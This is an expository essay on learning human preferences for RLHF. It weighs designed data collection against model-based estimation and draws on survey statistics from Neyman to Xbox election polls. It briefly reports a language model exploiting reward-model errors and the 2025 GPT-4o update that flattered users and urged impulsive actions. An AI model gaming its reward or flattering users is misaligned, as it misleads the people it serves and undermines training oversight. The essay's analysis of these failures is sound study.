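# Redesigning data collection versus refining estimators in learning human preferences

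## How preferences are learned from feedback, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is too stiff. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of "post-training", which turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. A newer part of post-training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Programs can't check tone, tact and helpfulness in this way, so developers still rely on people's choices,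 or on another model's imitation of them.

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences in three stages. They first train it on example answers so that it responds to requests. In the second stage, they show annotators, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, two or more candidate responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. They use the resulting preference dataset to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the last stage, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. No person looks at most of the responses produced in this stage. The reward model scores them in place of the annotators, so its mistakes pass into the finished system.

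### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the models knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

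The training data for this episode contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer, more courteous and more hedged. Any of these differences could have decided the choice, and it is impossible to tell which from a single comparison.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number. It reads the prompt with one response and returns a score, written *r*, then does the same for the other response. To connect scores with choices, developers normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

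$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives the second form. If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If GPT-4's answer scores 1 and the rival answer scores 0, the chance is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person actually made:

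$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

When the two answers in the South African comparison have equal scores, the loss is 0.69, and a training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other. Once the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31 and the push on the scores is about half as strong. If the annotator had picked "Jacob Zuma" at that point, the loss would have been 1.31 and the push almost three times as strong, in the opposite direction. Choices that had a low predicted probability therefore change the model most, even when the annotator made them by mistake.

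The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0, because the extra factor cancels. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt, so nobody has judged whether the answer about Ramaphosa is better than some other model's poem. As *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

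In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{average reward}-\tau\times(\text{distance from the starting model})$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets its weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard against it will exploit its errors. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that the standard version relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, with the scores implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

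If many comparisons resemble the South African one, and careful, qualified answers keep winning, the trained model will qualify everything. Something like this happened with InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many factors to say and listed several possible outcomes, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because they had instructed annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

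### Decisions before the data and decisions after

That suspicion concerns a choice made before anyone fitted a model. Such choices are called *design* here, and they include which prompts, candidate responses and annotators to use, and what question to ask in what format. *Estimation* covers the choices developers make once the answers are in, which are a choice model linking scores to preferences, a noise model for inconsistent answers, a weight for each record, and a way of combining answers from people who disagree. InstructGPT is an old system, but OpenAI described its decisions in unusual detail.

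| Decision | Group | What Ouyang and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Design | About 33,000, from users of OpenAI's test interface and from the contractors |
| Candidate responses | Design | Four to nine per prompt, mostly from a model trained on example answers |
| Annotators | Design | About 40 contractors chosen through a screening test, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia |
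| Question and format | Design | A ranking, under detailed written instructions that put helpfulness to the user first |
| Choice model | Estimation | Bradley–Terry |
| Noise model | Estimation | The same logistic curve for every contractor and every prompt |
| Weighting | Estimation | Equal weight per prompt, however many pairs its ranking yields |
| Aggregation | Estimation | One score, from everybody's choices pooled |

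Data collection and estimation constrain each other. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs in one sitting, so each pair takes little effort to collect, but the pairs are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the dataset as independent data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting, so a change in estimation fixed a problem caused by how the data was collected.

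The contractors disagreed on roughly 27% of comparisons. A more refined noise model could give each annotator a reliability, β, that multiplies the score gap. With a score gap of 1, an annotator with a β of 2 prefers the higher-scoring option 88% of the time, while one with a β of 0 chooses at random. But because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. Those comparisons don't show whether a second person would have agreed, so the refined model has to rely on other data. Developers also commonly collect information that their estimators don't use. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a win or loss for training.

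Aggregation is also a problem because one has to know what the single score should represent before choosing a method. Liu and colleagues list several candidates, including an average over people, a score for each subgroup and a score for each person. The data do not determine which of these to use.

### Sampling noise, bias and failures of identification

Errors in a learned preference can look alike but need different remedies. The most familiar source of error is sampling noise. If 73% of a population would choose GPT-4's answer, a random sample of 100 people will typically give a share within four or five points of the truth, and a random sample of 10,000 will typically come within half a point. More data of the same kind fully fixes this error, though collecting it can be expensive.

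Bias does not shrink as the dataset grows. One source of bias is selection, where the people or cases in the dataset differ from those the estimate is meant to describe. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives an example from outside AI, comparing two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021. The larger survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents and did not use a probability sample, missed the official figure by 37% on average. A designed survey of 2,700 people missed it by 14%. The larger survey's size also made its wrong estimate look precise.

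The other source of error is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses a case that fits the arithmetic above. Suppose an alternative is worth 0 to everyone, and an option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the other 30%. Each person in the majority picks the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the option wins 51% of comparisons. A standard reward model that assumes one shared set of values then scores the option just above zero and ranks it above the alternative, even though its average value is −2.3. Collecting a million more comparisons would still give a score just above zero.

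When a preference model is misspecified, how far the result is distorted can depend on which comparisons are collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, fitting it yields the closest approximation the model allows, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. For example, suppose people choose response A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and C over A 73%. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If the same people never compare C with A, the same estimator fits the data perfectly with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and predicts that A beats C 88% of the time.

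Identification fails when even unlimited data of the same kind would leave the answer open. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a choice reflects the true difference in value, multiplied by how much attention the annotator paid, plus a default leaning, such as a habit of picking the longer text. A 73% preference for GPT-4's answer could then mean a difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 2 with half attention, or a strong habit with no attention at all. Ten times the data would make the 73% more exact, but neither more data nor a larger reward model would show which explanation is right. An added assumption could single one out, but the answer would then come from the assumption rather than the data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Manski argues that identification problems are often the main difficulty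 in empirical work, and that researchers are tempted to hide them behind assumptions they cannot defend.

Bias is a middle case because a better analysis of the same records can remove it only sometimes, for instance by reweighting respondents when the dataset shows how they differ from the population. When the records lack the information needed for the correction, the problem becomes one of identification. Much work on faulty labels does not ask which of these situations applies. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often treat labelling errors as random or adversarial and plan to clean them up afterwards. They split the error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and passing conditions such as fatigue. An annotator who wrongly rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures for lack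 of medical knowledge will reject it again next week. Asking that person twice averages out the effect of fatigue but does not correct the error caused by missing knowledge.

The usual accuracy checks do not separate these errors either. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been in the training data. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised individual tastes, but it does not show whether the instruction to reward humility biased the answers, because that instruction could have affected both groups alike.

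### Which decisions to change

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it.

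One repair is to change the estimator so that it gives the clicks less weight. This is quick, but it discards useful information, since a thumbs-down usually does mean that an answer went wrong. The other is to change the data collection by asking users something different. A click records one person's immediate reaction to one answer, without comparing it to another answer or showing whether the advice turned out well. Collecting different data is slower and costs more. Lambert describes half a million dollars as a smaller contract for preference data, with deliveries typically spread over about six weeks.

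Researchers are similarly divided. Some, in the tradition of surveys and experiments, trust a known procedure for gathering data, while others trust an explicit model of how the data arose. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) leans towards the first group and calls for targeted interventions in place of passive collection. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic worry that some of the recorded answers are not preferences at all. When a learned preference is wrong, developers have to decide whether to change how they gather feedback or how they analyse the feedback they already have.

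## The case for designing the data collection

Statisticians were arguing about how to learn from people's answers long before anyone trained a reward model. Working on surveys, which use a small part of a population to learn about the whole, many of them concluded that it is safer to control how data are selected than to correct the data afterwards.

### Neyman's case against hand-picked samples

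In the 1920s statisticians had two accepted ways of choosing a sample. They could draw people or places at random, or use purposive selection, picking units that together resembled the population. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman argued that only random selection was fit for general use. His main example was an Italian survey that had gone wrong.

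Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to preserve about 15% of Italy's 1921 census records before the originals were destroyed. Later researchers might need the records for any purpose, so the sample had to represent the whole country. Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the national averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate. Those averages matched well, but the districts often differed from the country on other characteristics, and the spread of values was off even for the original seven.

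Part of the trouble was that the Italian method estimated average income from districts chosen for their birth rates, which meant assuming how income varies with the birth rate. It assumed a straight line. Neyman plotted the two for the Italian districts and found that the line was far from straight. He then made up a small population in which he could bend the line. For one of his samples, the Italian estimate was exact when the line was straight, and was wrong by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 units as he bent it further. A second estimate, which sorted the districts into groups, or strata, and scaled up each group's sample to the size of the group, was wrong by 0.08 units every time. Neyman admitted that other made-up populations would have favoured the Italian estimate. He cared more that the error of the stratified estimate did not depend on the shape of the line, which nobody could check without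 a far larger survey.

Random selection can still produce a bad sample, but it lets a researcher calculate how often the estimate will miss by a given amount, whatever the population is like. Neyman introduced the confidence interval for this purpose. This is a range, calculated from the sample by a fixed rule, that contains the true value in a chosen share of samples, such as 99%. He attributed good results from purposive selection to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". Statisticians call Neyman's kind of reasoning design-based inference because it relies on the known random procedure that selected the data, whereas model-based inference relies on an assumed statistical model of how the data arose.

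Gini and Galvani also had too few units. Neyman compared them to a gambler who stakes £100 on one bet instead of placing a hundred £1 bets, which would rarely win or lose more than £20 in total. He recommended small units for a survey of Polish workers, which sampled 1,621 of 123,383 districts, each with about 250 people. Preference datasets can also have too few units, since the many pairs from one InstructGPT ranking are not separate draws.

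Official statisticians gradually adopted Neyman's method. Brewer's *The Second Controversy* describes how the American statistician W. Edwards Deming heard Neyman in London in 1936 and arranged for US government statisticians to learn the approach. The 1940 US census then asked a sample of one person in twenty additional questions. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, gives a practical reason why national offices kept the method. A large official survey can cover hundreds of variables and produce thousands of estimates, which must be consistent with each other. Users need these estimates quickly, so statisticians have little time to build and defend a separate model for each one.

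Neyman had critics from the start. The British statistician Arthur Bowley asked whether the confidence interval was "a confidence trick", since it gives the long-run success rate of a method and not the chance that a particular interval is right. From the 1970s, Richard Royall and others also argued for model-based inference in surveys.

### Weighting by known probabilities

A random sample need not give every item the same chance of selection, as long as the researcher knows what each chance was. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two American statisticians who published it in 1952, uses those chances to undo the imbalance:

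$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of items in the pool, *y* is the answer for an item, and π is the item's chance of being sampled under the design. An item with a 1-in-90 chance, if sampled, counts 90 times, for itself and for 89 others like it that were left out. Over all the samples the design could produce, each item contributes an average of π × *y*/π = *y*, so the estimate is right on average whatever the answers are.

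Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 prompts, each with a long and a short answer, and wants to know how often people prefer the long one. The true figures are 80% for everyday prompts and 30% for medical ones. The developer draws 100 prompts of each kind at random and has annotators compare the answers.

| | Everyday prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 9,000 | 1,000 |
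| Number drawn | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 90 | 1 in 10 |
| Weight | 90 | 10 |
| Wins for the long answer in a typical sample | 80 | 30 |
| Weighted wins | 7,200 | 300 |

The weighted wins add up to 7,500 out of 10,000, or 75%, which is the true share. Without weights the long answer would have won 110 of 200 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

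$$\sqrt{0.9^2\times\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.036$$

or about 3.6 percentage points. The calculation contains no model of taste. It does not use the Bradley–Terry formula or assume that people want the same things from medical and everyday answers, and it would work equally well if their reasons for liking long answers were completely irregular.

The developer still has to decide how many prompts of each kind to draw. Neyman showed that the most precise overall estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its answers. In this example that means about 177 everyday and 23 medical prompts, and the overall standard error falls to 2.9 points. But the standard error for medical prompts alone roughly doubles, from 4.6 points to nearly 10, so a developer who worries about medical advice would keep the equal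 split. Kalton explains that a wrong guess about the spread makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Design-based statisticians can also use models without relying on them to be accurate. Kalton describes estimators that start with a working model's predictions for the whole pool and correct them using its weighted errors on the sampled items. Suppose a reward model predicted that the long answer would win 90% of the 10,000 comparisons, and the weighted sample showed that this was 15 points too high. The corrected estimate would again be 75%. A worse reward model would only widen the margin of error.

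According to Kalton, these guarantees require a complete register of the population, a known chance of selection above zero for every member, a response from everyone selected, and an analysis that uses the weights. In the early decades most people answered surveys, and statisticians treated the gaps as minor flaws. Response rates have since fallen so far that Kalton accepts that models are needed to account for people who are missing from the register or do not reply.

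### Why size does not make up for selection

A very large dataset does not remove the need for these conditions. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* magazine mailed ten million questionnaires about the US presidential election to people found through telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter rolls. About two million people replied, and 57% of them supported Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Kalton reports that researchers later reweighted the replies by how people said they had voted in 1932. The reweighted results showed Roosevelt winning but still greatly underestimated his share of the vote.

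Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error in such a sample:

$$\text{sample average}-\text{true average}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the spread of answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between whether a person's answer is in the dataset and what that answer is. The equation is a rearrangement of the definition of an average, so it holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true. In a random sample, ρ is tiny and shrinks as the population grows. When people select themselves, ρ may not shrink, and even a small value makes the estimate much less accurate.

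For example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers and half of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate the answer 1.05% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.95% of the time. The developer receives a million ratings, of which 52.5% are favourable. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but the real error is 2.5 points. In Meng's equation, ρ is 0.005, the square root is about 10 and σ is 0.5, which gives the same 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 answers would typically be about as accurate as the million ratings.

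A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 in a large survey before the 2016 US election, because Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a well-documented test of the equation, because researchers could check surveys against official vaccination records. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

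| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated first-dose vaccination at 70%. The official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten randomly chosen responses would have been as accurate as the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses in April. The confidence intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

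Both large surveys began with a random draw, Facebook from its active users and the Census Bureau from the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. The bias arose because the surveys missed people who were not on those lists or who ignored the invitation. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post, and the panel's operator supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos round by age and gender alone, the main variables that the Facebook survey used. With that weighting, it overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, against 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so careful recruitment probably explains more of the difference than weighting does. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy, though, since two of the three other small and medium-sized online surveys that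 Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, argues that no single number can sum up whether a survey suits every purpose. It estimates that the survey was worth thousands of responses a week for deciding which areas needed resources. The evidence on this is mixed, since Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with the official ranking in March 2021 but fairly well by May.

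German data also suggest that a random draw is only part of good design. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 34 surveys of adults under 60 with official vaccination records. The median error was 9.8 points. Surveys that drew people at random and let them answer in more than one way, such as online or on paper, had a median error of 4 points. Yet every randomly drawn survey that relied only on the telephone or only on the web overestimated vaccination. Weighting the answers afterwards generally helped, but most surveys were still significantly off with all their weights applied.

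### Experiments and adjusted comparisons

Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe randomisation as the key idea that surveys and experiments share. A survey randomises who answers, and an experiment randomises what each person receives. Annotators receive a prompt and a pair of responses, so choosing which pair each annotator sees raises the same problem as choosing which patient gets which drug.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical adjustment could replace an experiment. An American employment programme had randomly assigned disadvantaged applicants to supported work or a control group, so comparing their later earnings gave a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect. LaLonde replaced the control group with workers from national surveys and applied the adjustments that economists then used. Many of the estimates were far from the experimental one, and they disagreed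 with each other. Later researchers came closer with better ways of matching workers, but they could only confirm this by comparing their estimates with the experimental result.

Rubin (2008) argues in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* that when an experiment is impossible, researchers should design an observational study to resemble one before they look at any outcomes. Rubin writes that they will often have to reject a dataset because it lacks important background variables or because the groups have too little in common to compare. Most developers would find this demanding, since it can mean abandoning feedback they already have.

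In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, Rubin places randomised experiments and observational studies on a continuum. A medical trial in which 90% of patients ignore their assigned treatment, for example, may well be less reliable than a careful observational study.

### The argument applied to preference data

Several researchers now make this case for AI training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a causal version of the argument in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Stephanie Eckman, Barbara Plank and Frauke Kreuter have urged people who build training datasets to borrow from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues reach a similar position because they doubt that every recorded answer is a preference. The sampling part of the argument has four premises.

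Correcting a biased dataset requires ignorable selection, which means that once the analyst has accounted for everything on record, knowing which cases were observed reveals nothing more about the answers. Suppose that for the pool of 10,000 prompts, the developer relies on users who choose to give feedback. If medical users respond more often than everyday users, but within each group the decision to respond doesn't depend on which answer they prefer, reweighting by prompt type recovers the true 75%. Now suppose that within each group, people who prefer the long answer are twice as likely to respond. The long answer then wins 89% of the everyday comparisons and 46% of the medical ones, and the reweighted estimate is 85%, which is 10 points too high even though the weights for prompt type are correct.

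Feedback from ordinary users rarely meets this condition, because users both write the prompts and decide whether to click. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of technical terms, and tend to like such answers because of their profession. If the dataset does not record who is an expert, expertise is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both what people see and what they prefer. A reward model could then predict that everyone likes medical jargon. It is hard to say how common or large such effects are without a benchmark, so this premise rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurement.

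The developer cannot tell from the data whether the condition holds. In the example above, the long answer wins 89% of everyday comparisons and 46% of medical ones. The records would look the same if those were the true shares and taste had no influence on who responded. Meng makes the general point that everyone in a dataset has answered, so it contains no direct information about how answering is related to the answer. Election results and vaccination records can reveal the error after the fact, but there is no official count of how many people prefer long answers.

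A developer can make the condition hold by choosing prompts at random and assigning them to annotators at random, so that an annotator's expertise can't influence which prompts they see. Developers are also better placed than most survey organisations, because they usually have a full list of the prompts in their pool, they set the chances of selection, and they pay annotators to answer every item. The weak point is the choice of annotators. Forty contractors who passed a screening test are not a random sample of users, even if the developer assigns their work at random. A developer could put a question to randomly chosen users instead, but if only a tenth of them replied, the respondents would be self-selected.

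If all four premises hold, a controlled sample provides information that no analysis of the existing records can. The first and third premises are matters of logic and are hard to dispute unless a benchmark or a trusted assumption is available. The other two depend on the case. A new sample has less of an advantage if the developer has recorded everything that influences who responds, or if most of the chosen users would ignore the question.

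### Responses that no one has written yet

The main objection to this argument is that a random sample supports claims only about the pool it came from, while developers need a reward model to score responses that do not exist yet. The 75% describes a pool of 10,000 prompts with two existing answers each. If training on these comparisons makes the language model write answers three times as long as any in the pool, the sample contains no evidence about those longer answers.

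Survey statisticians have had a version of this dispute since the 1970s. Kalton recounts that analysts who used survey data to study general relationships argued that they did not care about the population sampled, and that the sampling design was irrelevant if the model was correct. Their opponents answered that no model is entirely correct and keeping the survey weights was safer. Meng's equation likewise concerns population averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals, which he called the harder problem, to a later paper.

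Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accept that random assignment is not enough to predict choices between unseen texts. They also assume that a limited set of features, such as length, style and factual correctness, captures everything about a response that affects its value to the reader. They further require overlap in those features, so that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. The expected choice between two new responses is then the average choice between observed responses with the same features.

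Good design can supply the overlap. Language models tend to answer work-related questions in a formal tone, so ordinary logs contain few informal answers to such questions, and the effects of topic and tone are hard to separate. A developer can commission more of these informal answers. In 1934, Neyman wrote that a researcher studying how one quantity changes with another gains precision by deliberately choosing individuals with widely spread values, though he thought such cases exceptional. They are normal in preference learning because a reward model has to learn how people's choices change with the features of a response. But no sampling procedure can establish that the chosen features are the right ones.

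A developer can also have annotators compare a new random sample of the model's responses after each round of training. The result describes the updated model without any assumption about taste. This method works well as a check on a finished model. During training, though, the reward model has to score many new responses between samples, and those scores depend on an assumed model of what people value.

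## The case for modelling the data at hand

A reward model scores responses that nobody has judged, much as a survey describes people whom nobody interviewed. From 1970, some survey statisticians argued that inferences about those people should be based primarily on a statistical model, and that random sampling mattered much less than Neyman had claimed.

### Predicting what nobody observed

The American statistician Richard Royall opened the argument with a 1970 paper that, in Brewer's description, reversed Neyman's position. Royall recommended purposive samples and conclusions drawn from a model. In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, he reasons that the sampled values are already known, so estimating a population average amounts to predicting the values outside the sample.

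Suppose a statistician wants the total number of patients discharged by 100 hospitals and knows how many beds each one has. If discharges (*y*) are roughly proportional to beds (*x*), Royall's estimate is

$$\text{total}=\sum_{\text{sampled}}y_i+\hat{\beta}\sum_{\text{not sampled}}x_i,\qquad \hat{\beta}=\frac{\sum_{\text{sampled}}y_i}{\sum_{\text{sampled}}x_i}$$

If ten hospitals with 4,000 beds between them report 12,000 discharges, there are three discharges per bed. The other 90 hospitals have 9,000 beds, so the model predicts 27,000 discharges for them and 39,000 in all. The formula does not use each hospital's chance of being sampled.

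Valliant (2025) gives the main reason for leaving that chance out in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*. A design-based margin of error describes all the samples that the statistician might have drawn, but the statistician has only one of them. If a fair draw happens to produce mostly large hospitals, the statistician can tell in advance from the bed counts that multiplying their average by 100 will overstate the total, even though the method would be right on average over other draws.

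Royall's first version of the theory went further and recommended sampling only the largest hospitals. That sample is the most precise if discharges are exactly proportional to beds on average and vary more in larger hospitals. But it fails badly if small hospitals discharge patients at a different rate, and by 1973 Royall had withdrawn the advice while keeping the rest of the theory. Royall then recommended balanced samples, in which the average size and the spread of sizes match those of the population, so that moderate errors in the model largely cancel out. Gini and Galvani had tried something similar with their Italian districts, but did it badly.

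Valliant describes a survey that shows why the withdrawal was wise. To estimate monthly natural gas output, the US Energy Information Administration surveyed about 220 large companies, which produced 85% to 90% of the gas, and used a model for the small ones. In 2008 the large companies increased production faster than the small ones, mostly because of shale gas. The model applied the same growth to the small companies, so the agency overestimated production in some states. Industry analysts claimed that the inflated figures had pushed down market prices.

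In 1983 Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping criticized the whole model-based approach. They simulated a population that departed from Royall's model too slightly for most checks to detect, and the model-based estimates were still substantially wrong. Brewer notes the obvious reply that a balanced sample would have prevented the distortion. That reply is fair, but it implies that how the sample is selected matters even to statisticians who reason from a model.

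Roderick Little proposes a compromise in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*. Little would base every inference on a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the unknown quantities, but would build the sampling design into that model. If the statistician sampled some groups more heavily, the model includes variables for those groups, and if the statistician sampled towns and then households within them, the model has a level for each. Little also requires 95% intervals to contain the truth in about 95% of repeated samples, which is Neyman's standard.

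In Little's view, design-based methods alone cover too few problems. They do not deal with missing or mistaken answers, and they can work poorly in small samples. If a long answer loses all ten comparisons in a small sample, the textbook formula gives an interval for its win rate from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every win rate equally likely gives an interval from about 0% to 28%. Little adds that weighted estimators such as Horvitz–Thompson rely on hidden models. Debabrata Basu illustrated this in 1971 with a satirical story about a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants and gives the most average one a 99% chance of selection. If that elephant is selected, the weighted formula estimates the herd's total weight as barely more than that one elephant's.

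### The same pool with volunteered comparisons

The pool of 9,000 everyday and 1,000 medical prompts illustrates how modelling can help. People prefer the long answer to 80% of the everyday prompts and 30% of the medical ones, so the true overall share is 75%. This time, instead of drawing a sample, the developer uses 1,000 comparisons that users volunteered, 990 on everyday prompts and 10 on medical ones.

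In a typical dataset of this kind the long answer wins 792 everyday comparisons and 3 medical ones, or 79.5% of the total. The developer can correct this by poststratification, which means estimating each group separately and then weighting the groups by their known sizes:

$$0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.30=0.75$$

The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.9^2\times\frac{0.8\times0.2}{990}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.3\times0.7}{10}}\approx0.018$$

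or about 1.8 percentage points. The 200 designed comparisons had a standard error of 3.6 points, or 2.9 with the best allocation, so the volunteered data give a more precise answer and cost nothing to collect. They are much less use for medical prompts alone, where ten comparisons leave a standard error of 14 points.

The correction works only if selection is ignorable within each type of prompt. If the volunteers who ask medical questions prefer the long answer 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%, the reweighted estimate becomes 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%. With ten times as many volunteers, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, but the estimate stays at 78% and its 95% interval no longer contains the true value.

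Even so, the biased estimate has about the same typical error as the 200 designed comparisons, since its 3-point bias and 1.9-point standard error combine to about 3.6 points. A developer with a small budget could reasonably choose either. The difference is that a larger designed sample would reduce the error, and the designed sample's stated margin would be accurate.

### Election forecasts from Xbox players

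The best-known success of this approach comes from the 2012 US presidential election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used daily polls of players on Microsoft's Xbox console in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). About 345,000 players gave more than 700,000 responses, according to Newscana's *Gamers polled on Xbox can predict US election results* (2014). Anyone with an Xbox could opt in, and most who did were young white men.

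Simple reweighting fails with such a sample because many groups of voters contain few players or none. Wang and colleagues used multilevel regression and poststratification, which divides the electorate into narrow cells by characteristics such as age, sex, education and state. A statistical model then estimates support in each cell, relying partly on similar cells when data are scarce. Suppose three of four older women in one cell support Mitt Romney, while support in similar cells averages 55%. If the model gives the similar cells the weight of 16 extra responses, its estimate is (4 × 75% + 16 × 55%) / 20, or 59%. The final step averages the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the electorate, so that older women count fully even though few of them play.

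The adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading analysts, who combined hundreds of traditional polls. That is good for such an odd sample, but the benchmark is modest, because state polls in US elections have missed the result by about twice their stated margins of error.

The choice of variables also mattered. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox responses first for demographics, then for party affiliation as well. Most of the apparent swings in support during the campaign were changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond. The demographic adjustment had missed this because two voters of the same age, sex and state can belong to different parties. Among voters matched on party as well, those who responded were much more like those who did not, so selection came closer to being ignorable.

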